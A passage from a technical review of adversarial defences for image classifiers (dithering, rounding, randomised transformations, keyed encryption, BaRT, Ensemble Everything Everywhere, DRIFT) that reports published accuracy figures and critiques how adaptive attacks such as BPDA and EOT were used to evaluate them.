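Measured accuracy was much higher than guaranteed accuracy. Zhang and Liang tested an ImageNet classifier on 1,000 photographs, from which the organisers of an attack and defence competition had removed images that classifiers often got wrong. RandDisc used five palette colours and noise of 32 grey levels. For the attack, they replaced the rounding with RandMix, a smooth version that gives each pixel a weighted average of the palette colours. They then ran ten PGD steps, averaging the gradient over 100 draws at each step:

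| Defence | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Plain rounding to four levels | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| RandMix | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |
| RandDisc | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Rounding alone gave almost no protection. At 1/255, noise alone did as well as RandDisc, but the palette made a large difference at 2/255 and 4/255. Part of this difference came from taking the palette from the image. When Zhang and Liang used eight fixed colours instead, RandMix's accuracy at 4/255 fell from about 30% to 15.9%. A palette that changes with each random draw also adds randomness, which may have made the attack less effective.

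Ten PGD steps are few for attacking a defence with noisy gradients, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. The defence also reduced accuracy on clean images. In a milder setting, with ten colours and noise of 16 grey levels, RandDisc lowered clean accuracy from 97.1% to 88.6%.

On MNIST, where pixel values are well separated, RandDisc raised accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.1 from 12.0% to 94.4%. It helped much less on CIFAR-10 when Dong and Mao tested it with ten colours and noise of only four grey levels. Accuracy was 82.64% on clean images, 40.68% under 20-step PGD at 4/255, and 19.77% at 8/255. With 25 colours, clean accuracy rose to 86.34%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 fell to 2.16%. Their own method rounds overlapping patches of pixels instead of single pixels, and the version with four-by-four patches was 68.04% accurate at 8/255. They do not explain how their attack computed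 gradients through the rounding step, so gradient masking may account for some of that accuracy.

### Dither as a training aid

Before researchers used dithering as a defence, *Dither is Better than Dropout for Regularising Deep Neural Networks* (Simpson, 2015) used the idea to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does poorly on new ones. In signal processing, adding noise before a nonlinear step makes the resulting distortion depend less on the signal. Simpson treated the network's own nonlinear functions as that step and added uniform random noise to the training images. The method did not include rounding, so it was a form of noise training.

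Simpson trained small networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on only 256 MNIST images and tested them on 10,000. The experiment compared dither with dropout, which randomly switches off half the units during training, and with no regularisation. Dither and dropout reached almost the same test error, generally lower than without regularisation, but dither reached it in fewer passes through the data. All the networks started from the same random weights, so the comparison does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

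A follow-up, *Parallel Dither and Dropout for Regularising Deep Neural Networks* (2015), updated the network after every image instead of after a batch. Neither dither nor dropout helped with a single random draw per update. When Simpson averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of each image, dither helped again, and combining it with dropout gave the lowest test error. Bishop's expansion may explain this, because the slope terms cancel only when training averages over many draws. Both papers measured learning speed and error on clean digits, but neither tested the networks against adversarial images.

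## Do classifiers that see dithered images resist attack?

Dithering preserves the average brightness of small areas, so a perturbation that shifts those averages should survive it. Yet published tests report high accuracy under attack for classifiers that see dithered images. Lo and Patel dithered images in both training and use, as did Aprilpyone, Kinoshita and Kiya (2019) in *Adversarial Robustness by One Bit Double Quantization for Visual Classification*. MoNet, a defence that also encrypts the pixels, does the same. Belousov and colleagues dithered images only in use. None of these studies trained a network on dithered images and then ran it on undithered ones, so their results measure dithering as a filter and cannot show whether training on dithered images improves the network's weights.

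The reported scores depend heavily on the attack, including whether the attacker alters the image before or after dithering and whether the attack computes its gradient through every step of the defence.

### Perturbing an image after rounding

Aprilpyone and colleagues considered an unusual attacker, who perturbs an image after it has been dithered to two levels but before it reaches the classifier. Their system then rounds the image again. Every dithered value is either 0 or 255, so this rounding restores the dithered image exactly unless the attacker moves a value by about half the full range. Even with an attack budget of 64 grey levels, the network therefore received the same input as it would without an attack, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 85.28%.

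This protection comes entirely from the second rounding, and it disappears if the attacker alters the picture before the dithering. An attacker can also defeat it by changing fewer pixels by larger amounts. In *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access*, a thesis by the first author of the earlier paper, Maung Maung (2022) flipped a random 10% of the pixels in the direction of the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 31.72%. Such an attack exceeds any usual L∞ budget, but the changes may be hard to notice in a dithered picture.

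The order of rounding and attack may also explain some striking results for plain rounding. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on images rounded to four values, each the midpoint of a bin 64 grey levels wide, and attacked the networks with one-step FGSM. On CIFAR-10, one such network was 82% accurate on clean images, 79.1% at 8/255, 79.3% at 16/255 and 39.6% at 32/255.

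Accuracy collapsed only when the attacker's budget reached 32 grey levels, exactly half a bin. If the attacker had altered the images before rounding, doubling the budget from 8 to 16 grey levels should already have lowered accuracy, because the share of evenly spread values pushed into the next bin would have risen from about 9% to about 19%.

The results on MNIST digits follow the same pattern. One network, whose weights could take only two values, scored 96.4% both on clean digits and at an attack budget of 0.1, but fell to 60.7% at 0.2 and 62.3% at 0.3. Half a bin is about 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.1 to an already rounded value would vanish when the system rounded it again, while a change of 0.2 or 0.3 would move it by one level. The paper does not state the order of the steps, but these scores are what one would expect if the attack perturbed rounded images.

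The attack was weak. An ordinary network in the same tests kept 61.1% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, whereas Lo and Patel reduced an ordinary network to 0.01% at that budget with five steps of PGD. Panda and colleagues themselves say resisting multi-step attacks requires adversarial training.

### Plain rounding against stronger attacks

Plain rounding has done badly when the attacker alters the original image and uses BPDA. *Feature Distillation* (2018) tested several transformations on ImageNet against 100 steps of this attack and found that reducing the number of levels gave no protection. JPEG compression raised accuracy under attack to 45%, but only at a quality so low that clean accuracy fell from 78% to 61%. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) also notes that BPDA with the identity function as its stand-in was enough to break colour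 reduction and JPEG compression.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, retraining on rounded images helped classifiers resist attack, but it hardly helped when the starting network was adversarially trained and the attack budget was larger.

One experiment rounded images only during training. Miyazato, Wang and colleagues, in *Reinforcing the Robustness of a Deep Neural Network to Adversarial Examples*, rounded each CIFAR-10 training image to various numbers of levels and updated the network on whichever version gave the highest loss. They then attacked it with FGSM examples built on a different, ordinary network:

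| Training of the ResNet | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 63.9% | 45.2% | 30.4% |
| Rounded images, highest loss | 86.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 88.3% | 80.6% | 71.1% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 81.3% | 77.7% | 70.5% | 61.4% |

The test images were not rounded, so the gain of about 11 points at 8/255 must come from the classifier's weights. But adversarial training with the smaller budget did better in every column, including clean accuracy. The attack, a single step transferred from another network, was also among the easiest available.

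### Training on dithered images

Lo and Patel trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 images that they had dithered to two levels per colour with the Floyd–Steinberg method. They compared this with other transformations, with and without adversarial training. For rounding, JPEG compression and dithering, their attack was BPDA with the identity as the stand-in. These are the results for PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

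| Transformation | Clean, ordinary training | PGD, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03% | 0.01% | 83.31% | 51.15% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.17% | 0.20% | 75.96% | 44.59% |
| JPEG compression | 90.06% | 2.97% | 24.97% | 38.99% |
| Plain rounding, two levels | 78.87% | 15.26% | 71.66% | 47.34% |
| Floyd–Steinberg dithering | 88.57% | 9.53% | 84.37% | 60.01% |

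Dithering alone does not protect the classifier. Five steps of PGD fooled the network on more than 90% of images, even though the attack's identity approximation ignores how dithering spreads errors from pixel to pixel. Lo and Patel also found that the attack moved the values in the network's last convolutional layer much less with dithering than without it, but the movement was evidently still large enough to change the label.

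The case for dithering therefore depends on the results of combining it with adversarial training. Adding dithering to an adversarially trained network, which is the right baseline, raised robust accuracy by 8.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Using BPDA does not automatically produce a gain, since plain rounding faced the same kind of attack and ended up below the baseline.

There is reason to doubt the size of the gain, because the training used the same five-step attack as the test. A network can lower its loss in such training either by becoming robust or by making that particular attack ineffective. The JPEG network seems to have done the latter, since the attack raised its accuracy from 24.97% on clean images to 38.99%. It may have learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation, which the attack computes using that label.

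One result for the dithered network is nearly as odd. Lo and Patel also tested attacks that multiply pixel values by a factor instead of adding to them, and trained a separate network against each attack. Under the L2 version of the multiplicative attack, accuracy was 1.07% with ordinary training and 88.44% with adversarial training. The 88.44% is higher than the 84.37% clean accuracy in the table, but the two figures come from different networks, so they don't directly break the rule that an attack cannot raise accuracy. A better comparison is the 88.57% that a dithered network achieved on clean images after ordinary training. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and a working attack lowers accuracy further. Since the two together lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points, the network has probably learned to disable the attack.

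The clean accuracies in the table may be a milder sign of the same problem. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.7 points for the undithered network but only 4.2 for the dithered one. Training against a weaker attack is easier, so the smaller drop may mean that the attack was less effective against dithered images during training. The additive L2 attack has a separate fault. Its listed step size is 3.0 and its budget is 1.0, so every step overshoots the budget and the projection mostly keeps the latest direction, which leaves little room for gradual improvement.

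If error diffusion does make BPDA's gradients inaccurate, as Lo and Patel expected, the dithering may only be masking the gradients. A better test would attack the finished network in ways that it did not encounter in training:

- PGD with hundreds of steps and several random starts, on both the dithered and the undithered network;
- a search limited to perturbations that are constant over small blocks of pixels, which dithering largely preserves;
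- adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network without dithering;
- Square Attack or another query attack, which would meet no randomness, because Floyd–Steinberg dithering always gives the same output for the same image.

No independent team appears to have published such a test. Five attack steps are so few that adding more could by itself change the result. When Zheltonozhskii and colleagues ran PGD for more than seven steps against their noisy network, the network's accuracy fell by about 16 points, nearly twice the gain that Lo and Patel attribute to dithering.

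### Dithering in front of a frozen network

Belousov and colleagues mainly tested a version of DINOv2 with 21 million parameters, which they did not retrain. Each attack ran for 50 steps with an L∞ budget of 3/255. Besides PGD, they used MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next, and the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA). SIA makes several copies of the image, randomly flips, rotates, resizes or otherwise alters blocks of each, and averages the gradients. The resulting perturbation tends to survive changes to the image, which makes SIA a hard test for defences of this kind.

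In the main experiments the attacker worked on the undefended network and ignored the dithering. The table gives classification accuracy on Pascal VOC photographs for different numbers of levels (K), with and without a Gaussian blur after the dithering:

| Levels (K) | Gap in grey levels | Clean | SIA | Clean, with blur | SIA, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dithering | – | 94.89% | 0.39% | 90.83% | 69.72% |
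| 2 | 255 | 27.52% | 27.79% | 89.25% | 80.21% |
| 3 | 128 | 91.74% | 75.23% | 90.83% | 79.55% |
| 4 | 85 | 93.32% | 55.44% | 90.83% | 77.72% |
| 5 | 64 | 94.23% | 33.29% | 91.09% | 75.49% |
| 8 | 36 | 93.71% | 6.42% | 90.83% | 72.08% |
| 20 | 13 | 94.89% | 0.66% | 90.83% | 70.38% |

The number of levels, K, sets the size of the rounding errors. If the errors are evenly spread, their standard deviation is the gap between levels divided by √12. When K is 3, this is about 37 grey levels, much larger than a perturbation of three grey levels, but when K is 20 it is only about four. Belousov and colleagues recommend a K of 3 to 5, preferably with the blur.

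Plain rounding to three levels was less accurate than dithering, both on clean images and under SIA. Its accuracy under the attack was 65.66%, or 73.39% with the blur.

Much of the protection comes from the blur, though. Blurring alone had the same 90.83% clean accuracy as three-level dithering with blur, and kept 69.72% accuracy under SIA. Adding dithering raised accuracy under SIA by about ten points, but under PGD only from 88.60% to 88.99%.

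Resistance to an oblivious attack is also easy to achieve. Mirroring each photograph raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 31.45%. In a second task, finding other photographs of the same building, mirroring raised the score under PGD from 0.46% to 82.02%, close to its clean value of 85.49%. An attacker could defeat this defence by mirroring the image before computing the gradient. High scores for dithering against the same attacks are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

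The same caution applies to two of the paper's most impressive results. On a DINOv2 network with 300 million parameters, three-level dithering without blur gave a retrieval score of 88.85% under SIA, slightly above its clean score of 88.58%, while the undefended network scored 1.56%. On PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, SIA cut accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 95.94% to 70.97%. Three-level dithering kept it at 88.33%, but blur alone kept it at 87.92%. The paper reports no adaptive attack on either model.

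### The informed attack

For the smaller DINOv2 network, Belousov and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. At each step, the attack rounds the current image to a chosen number of levels, with probability 1 or 1/2, and computes the gradient with the straight-through estimator. They tried five numbers of levels at each probability and reported the lowest of the ten accuracies. For three-level dithering with blur, accuracy under SIA fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%.

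As the paper describes it, this attack leaves out the blur, which is a serious omission. A blur is a weighted average with an exact gradient, so an attacker doesn't need to approximate it. The blur covers nine by nine pixels. If a perturbation moves each pixel by three grey levels with a random sign, the blur shrinks it to about 0.36 levels. If it moves a whole area in the same direction, all three levels remain. An attacker who computed the gradient through the blur would find these smooth perturbations, while one who ignores the blur uses much of the perturbation budget on fine detail that the blur mostly removes.

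Results for blur without dithering suggest that it could matter a lot whether the attack allows for the blur. The informed SIA attack left that defence with 67.37% accuracy. Lo and Patel used an attack that did allow for the blur, and the accuracy of a network trained on blurred images fell from 90.17% to 0.20%. Their attack had a larger budget and their images were much smaller, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, an attack that barely affects plain blurring is not a convincing test of dithering with blur.

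The informed attack did not account for the blur, and it did more damage where there was none. For four-level dithering without the blur, it lowered accuracy under SIA from 55.44% to 45.87%. For five-level dithering under MI-FGSM, it lowered accuracy from 62.12% to 40.63% without the blur, but only from 87.16% to 86.24% with it. Belousov and colleagues read this as evidence that the blur is a second line of defence, but it could equally mean that the attack was weaker because it left out the blur.

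The attack's treatment of rounding was weak too. The table shows the accuracy of three-level dithering with blur under each of the ten versions of informed SIA. The second column gives the share of evenly spread pixel values that a change of three grey levels in one direction can push across a rounding threshold:

| Levels used in the attack | Values that can cross a threshold | Accuracy, rounding half the time | Accuracy, always rounding |
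|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4% | 81.00% | 89.91% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 79.29% | 86.37% |
| 9 | 9.4% | 78.90% | 83.22% |
| 12 | 12.9% | 77.33% | 79.95% |
| 15 | 16.5% | 77.98% | 79.03% |

The attack that always rounds to three levels, as the defence does, was the weakest version, although an attack that imitates the defence ought to be the strongest. It left accuracy within one point of its clean value. The strongest version used 12 levels and skipped the rounding half the time. Always rounding weakened the attack even on the network with no defence, which kept 91.61% accuracy instead of 0.39%.

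Belousov and colleagues suggest that constant rounding constrains the gradients too much. A more specific explanation is that, with three levels, hardly any pixel value can cross a threshold, so the rounded image barely changes between steps. If the attack uses plain rounding, it computes almost the same gradient 50 times and amounts to little more than FGSM. With more levels, more values can cross, and the attack gets steadily stronger down the last column. In real error diffusion, by contrast, small changes can alter the pattern of dots over a wide area.

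The reported minimum probably also overstates the defence's robustness, because it is the lowest of ten average accuracies. An attacker who tried all ten versions on each photograph, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks, would reduce accuracy at least as much as the best single version, and probably more.

A stronger test would run the whole defence in the forward pass at every step, with the same number of levels, true error diffusion and the blur. The backward pass would use the exact gradient of the blur and an approximation only for the dithering. The gradient at a single pattern of dots may be erratic, so the attacker could average it over slightly shifted or noisy copies of the image. The attack could first be tried on blur alone, which a sound attack should break easily. It would then be run with more steps and larger budgets, and a query attack would be tried as well. Belousov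 and colleagues released their code, so others can build on it.

They also compared dithering with diffusion denoising, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative network to remove both the noise and the perturbation. With strong noise, denoising had only 80.60% accuracy on clean images, about ten points lower than three-level dithering with blur. Under the informed SIA attack, the two were almost level, at 77.98% for denoising and 77.33% for dithering. Dithering's main advantage in these tests is that it lowers accuracy on clean images less and needs no second network.

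### Adding a secret key

Floyd–Steinberg dithering is public and deterministic, so an attacker can reproduce it exactly. MoNet, which Ge, Chau and Li introduced in 2020, adds encryption that the attacker cannot reproduce. In *Using Randomness to Defend Against Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, Ge describes how MoNet first dithers the image to reduce its number of colours, then encrypts the pixels with AES, a standard cipher, under a random secret key, and classifies the encrypted pixels. Ge reports that MoNet makes adversarial examples much less likely to transfer, with a small loss of accuracy on clean images.

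Dithering probably makes the encryption workable. Encryption replaces similar colours with unrelated codes, which would leave a network little to learn from if the image had millions of colours. Dithering to two levels per channel leaves only eight colours. If the system encrypts each pixel separately under a fixed key, each colour always becomes the same code, and the network can learn what the eight codes mean from the patterns they form.

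Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defence to use a secret key, because the key is not part of the design. An attacker who has the network's weights but not the key can still compute how the loss depends on the encrypted values, but cannot tell which change to the original picture would produce a given change in those values. Aprilpyone and Kiya (2021), in *Block-Wise Image Transformation With Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, similarly say that their own keyed defence hides the gradients only from those who lack the key.

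Under this assumption, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) reported accuracy of 91.55% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 89.66% under attack at 8/255. They divided each image into blocks and used a secret key to shuffle the pixels within each block, in both training and use. The accuracy under attack is far above the best on RobustBench for that budget, but the comparison is unfair to the adversarially trained models there because their attackers know everything the defender knows.

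The key also differs from the noise in a randomised classifier. An attacker cannot steal that noise in advance, because the classifier generates it afresh each time. The key has to stay the same for as long as the network is in use, because the network has learned to classify only images encrypted with that key. An attacker who can copy the weights from a server may well find the key there too.

An attacker may not need the key. If MoNet's encryption amounts to a table of eight codes, anyone who sees a few images before and after encryption can write down the table, however strong the cipher is. They could then treat the defence as ordinary dithering followed by a known substitution. As with thermometer encoding, the identity function would approximate that substitution poorly, but a weighted average of the codes for nearby colours would give a usable gradient.

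Query attacks don't require the key, because the system encrypts every image the attacker submits. With a fixed key and deterministic dithering, the same image always gets the same answer, so the attacker doesn't have to average over repeated queries.

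## Do random transformations survive adaptive attacks?

A fixed key or dithering rule always turns the same picture into the same input. Many other defences resize, crop, blur or recolour each picture at random when the classifier is in use, so an attacker cannot know exactly what the network will receive. These defences usually had high accuracy in their first tests, but later attacks lowered it, mostly by using better gradients and averaging over more random draws.

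### Random resizing and padding

In 2017 Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each image to a random size and adding a random amount of zero padding to each side. The network needs no retraining. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022), the defence came second in a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Xie and colleagues had tested it against an attack that reused a small, fixed set of sizes and positions instead of drawing new ones at random each time.

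An attacker can compute useful gradients through both resizing and padding, so EOT with fresh random draws is enough to attack them. With an L∞ budget of about 8/255, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 0%. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any misclassification.

### Cropping, smoothing and quilting

Guo and colleagues tested three random transformations on ImageNet:

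- **Cropping** takes 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-by-224 photograph, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions.
- **Total variance minimisation** keeps a random half of the pixel values and builds a smooth image that roughly agrees with them.
- **Quilting** rebuilds the photograph from five-by-five patches of clean photographs. For each position it picks at random among the ten closest matches in a database of a million patches.

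If x is the image and M is 1 for the values kept and 0 for the rest, the second method looks for the image z that solves

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much smoothness counts.

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong defence should be both random and hard to differentiate. With randomness, one perturbation has to work on a range of inputs. Quilting also chooses patches discretely, so the attacker has no gradient.

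The first attacks ignored the transformations. A network trained on ordinary photographs, which could label at most 76% of them correctly, correctly labelled 40–60% of attacked images with cropping and 30–40% with the other two methods. Training on transformed images raised accuracy a great deal when the attacks were still made using the ordinary network. With quilting, a retrained ResNet-50 was 70.07% accurate on clean images and at least 64.11% accurate under each of four attacks.

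Accuracy was lower when the attacker had the retrained network's weights but still ignored the transformation. The table compares these results with ensemble adversarial training, which uses one-step adversarial examples generated from several networks. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and moves the image towards it. In each case the perturbation's L2 norm averaged about 6% of the image's.

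| Defence | Clean | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

The comparison favours the transformations, as Guo and colleagues acknowledged, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but not about the transformations. That network was also trained only on one-step attacks, which explains why it did well against FGSM and badly against the other attacks.

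BPDA and EOT deal with the two obstacles that Guo and colleagues had relied on. With them, Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% using a root-mean-square change of 0.005 per pixel value, or about 1.3 grey levels. For a photograph of medium brightness, this is about a sixth of the perturbation used in the table.

### Randomized Squeezing

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) introduces Randomized Squeezing, which adds noise to feature squeezing, an earlier defence that rounds or smooths an image before classification. The method adds a uniform random value between −δ and δ to each pixel value, clips the result to the valid range and then squeezes it. It uses an existing network without retraining and classifies each image only once.

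On ImageNet they used δ = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Their oblivious attacks targeted the network without its defence:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average over nine oblivious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 68.00% | 52.11% |
| Noise, then rounding to 16 levels | 61.00% | 67.88% |
| Noise alone | 64% | 67.82% |

Accuracy can be higher in the attack column than in the clean column here because the attacks start from photographs that the network labels correctly, while the clean sample includes some that it gets wrong. Noise alone did as well as noise with rounding. On CIFAR-10, adding noise of up to 0.05 before rounding to 16 levels raised average accuracy under attack only from 44.82% to 48.92%, and lowered clean accuracy from 93.11% to 81.27%.

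Sharad and colleagues then combined BPDA with EOT on 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. The network's average score for the target label approached 1, so the defence failed. Cropping failed too, as did a version of region-based classification, which labels random points around the image instead of the image itself.

Randomness did slow the attack. Without it, the attack raised the average target score to 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps. Against Randomized Squeezing, it took about 45 steps to reach 0.6 with δ = 0.1 and 140 with δ = 0.2. The perturbations also had to be larger. Sharad and colleagues suggested that this might be enough protection where an attacker has little time or must keep the distortion very small. But 140 steps is a small number for an attacker who can prepare an image in advance.

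### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) asked in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* whether many weak defences could combine into a strong one. Their method, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, noise, swirling, zooming and changes of colour or contrast. Attackers could defeat each one individually. BaRT applies up to ten randomly chosen transformations to each image, in random order and at random strengths. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the transformed images.

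NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 65% with the defence. Under attack, the network was 16% accurate with five transformations and 36% accurate with ten, compared with 0% for an undefended network. The often-repeated claim of a 24-fold improvement comes from comparing the 36% with the 1.5% accuracy of an adversarially trained network, which is a very low baseline.

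The attack required a lot of computation for its time, with 40 PGD steps and 40 draws per step. For transformations without a useful gradient, the team trained small neural networks to imitate them. Running all the tests took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, a server with several graphics processors. The team argued that needing this much computation could itself deter attackers.

The designers also checked whether successive attack steps pointed in the same direction. They measured absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel steps and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.283 without transformations and 0.016 with ten. They concluded that no single perturbation could work against so many combinations of transformations. However, poor gradient estimates would produce the same pattern. The steps were also not completely unrelated, since random directions in an image of that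 size would average about 0.002.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that the gradients were indeed at fault. The original code was not available, so they rebuilt BaRT and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked it with 40 steps of PGD and EOT at 16/255, and varied only how the attack computed gradients through the transformations:

| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy with 26 transformations | Accuracy with the 21 differentiable ones |
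|---|---|---|
| Mostly from imitating networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Clean accuracy was about 88% in both cases. The imitating networks used in the original evaluation worked less well than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Each output pixel of an imitating network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels much farther. The networks had also learned from untransformed images, but during the attack they received images that had already gone through other transformations. Because the gradient passes through several transformations in turn, one bad approximation can spoil the whole estimate.

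### A stronger attack on random transformations

BaRT's designers set the strengths of its transformations by eye, so better tuning might have made it more robust. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built a defence from a pool of 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and tuned it automatically for accuracy under attack. The defence classifies several randomly transformed copies of an image and averages the scores.

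They also improved the attack. Ordinary EOT computes the cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the losses. Their attack averages the logits first and then raises the margin

maxⱼ≠ᵧ Fⱼ − Fᵧ

where F is the vector of average logits and y is the correct label. Cross-entropy gives almost no gradient for a draw that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, so a few other draws can dominate the average. The margin gives every draw equal weight, and the resulting gradients vary less from one sample to the next.

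The attack reduced the effect of noisy gradients in two more ways. It gave less weight to gradients that pass through the network's residual blocks and more to those that take the shortcut connections around them. It also kept several running totals of past gradients, each discounting older gradients at a different rate, and stepped in the direction of their average.

| Attack or defence | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
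|---|---|---|
| Tuned defence, no attack | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| Tuned defence, AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Tuned defence, PGD with EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| Tuned defence, new attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |
| Same defence with adversarial training, new attack | 8.68% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training alone | 37.10% | 45.30% |

On Imagenette, an evaluation using only PGD with EOT would have overstated robust accuracy by more than 64 percentage points. All three changes to the attack mattered. Accuracy fell only to 23% with the running totals alone, and to 51% with only the new loss and the shortcut weighting.

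AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier misclassifies it. That makes sense for a deterministic classifier, but a randomised one may have made the mistake because of an unlucky draw. It works better to keep raising the average loss over the random draws.

Adversarial training alone beat both random transformations and the two combined on both datasets. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the combination's weaker result to the attack used in training. Their best attack needed over 1,000 steps before accuracy on the tuned defence levelled off, but they could run only 50 steps during training, so the network learned from weak adversarial examples.

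Random transformations kept some robustness on CIFAR-10. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes BaRT as one of the few defences to withstand attacks designed for it, citing 29% accuracy. That is well below what adversarial training achieves.

Another way to use many transformations is to train a separate network for each. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, examined an ensemble built from 72 transformations. For reversible ones, such as shifts and rotations, an attacker can perturb the transformed image and then undo the transformation. PGD examples built this way on a single network reduced the whole ensemble to 32.64% accuracy on average. Accuracy under PGD was around 50% with irreversible transformations, and Liao and colleagues concluded that these transformations supplied most of the robustness.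 But they tested the irreversible ensembles only with attacks transferred from individual networks, so a stronger attack might remove some of the difference. Adding more networks did not increase robustness.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* revived the idea of combining many random views of an image, but within a single network. The defence shrinks copies of the image to several sizes, adds Gaussian noise to each, enlarges them again and adds more noise. It also applies random shifts and changes of contrast and colour. The network trains on stacks of these copies, and linear classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the classes separately.

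A rule called CrossMax combines those scores. It works on a table with one row per layer and one column per class:

1. Subtract the largest score in each row, so that every layer's favourite class scores 0.
2. Subtract the largest score in each column, so that no layer can raise a class far above the others.
3. For each class, output the third-highest remaining score.

The designers reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was over 90%, higher than for most adversarially trained models, and each prediction needed only one pass through the network. They also found that an unlimited attack towards the label "cat" produced a picture with cat-like features. Robust networks often behave like this, so the result seemed to show that the gradients were useful.

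Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, it was 88.9% accurate without an attack. Robust accuracy fell to 61.8% under AutoAttack, 54.0% under plain PGD, 32.6% once the attack avoided CrossMax, 27.5% with EOT and 11.3% after tuning. Plain PGD was probably more effective than AutoAttack because its 500 steps averaged out some of the randomness.

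The largest drop came from bypassing CrossMax. Each class's output depends on one layer's score and the maxima subtracted from it, so the gradient is zero for most of the scores in the table and jumps whenever the ranking changes. Zhang and colleagues instead attacked a simplified model that used a plain average, then transferred the images to the real defence.

A second attack used AutoPGD on the same simplified model. It started with three times the permitted budget, then twice, and finished within the budget, which helped it find promising directions early. This left 13.8% accuracy, and taking the better of the two attacks left 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.6%.

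The 10.9% is imprecise because it comes from only 100 images. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 6% to 19%, all of it far below 61.8%. The reported spread of 2.4 points is narrower because it reflects only repeated random runs on the same images. Zhang and colleagues could not test the designers' strongest versions, which used larger networks and adversarial training, because neither the models nor their training code was public.

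The bug in the first attack report allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues added a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein to the corrected version. The corrected attack still removes most of the claimed robustness, but the defence keeps a little.

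The cat-like perturbations were poor evidence of robustness. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced recognisable perturbations but had low robustness on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks. Robust networks tend to have gradients that people can interpret, but such gradients do not prove that a network is robust.

### DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tried to make averaging over random draws less useful to the attacker. They place four small filters in front of an existing classifier, which stays unchanged, and choose one at random for each prediction. Each filter has two convolutional layers and adds its output to the original image:

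f(x) = x + C₂(ReLU(C₁(x)))

Here C₁ and C₂ are the convolutions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the filters so that an attack on one is a poor guide to the others. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the loss gradients with respect to the image through two filters, their "gradient consensus" is

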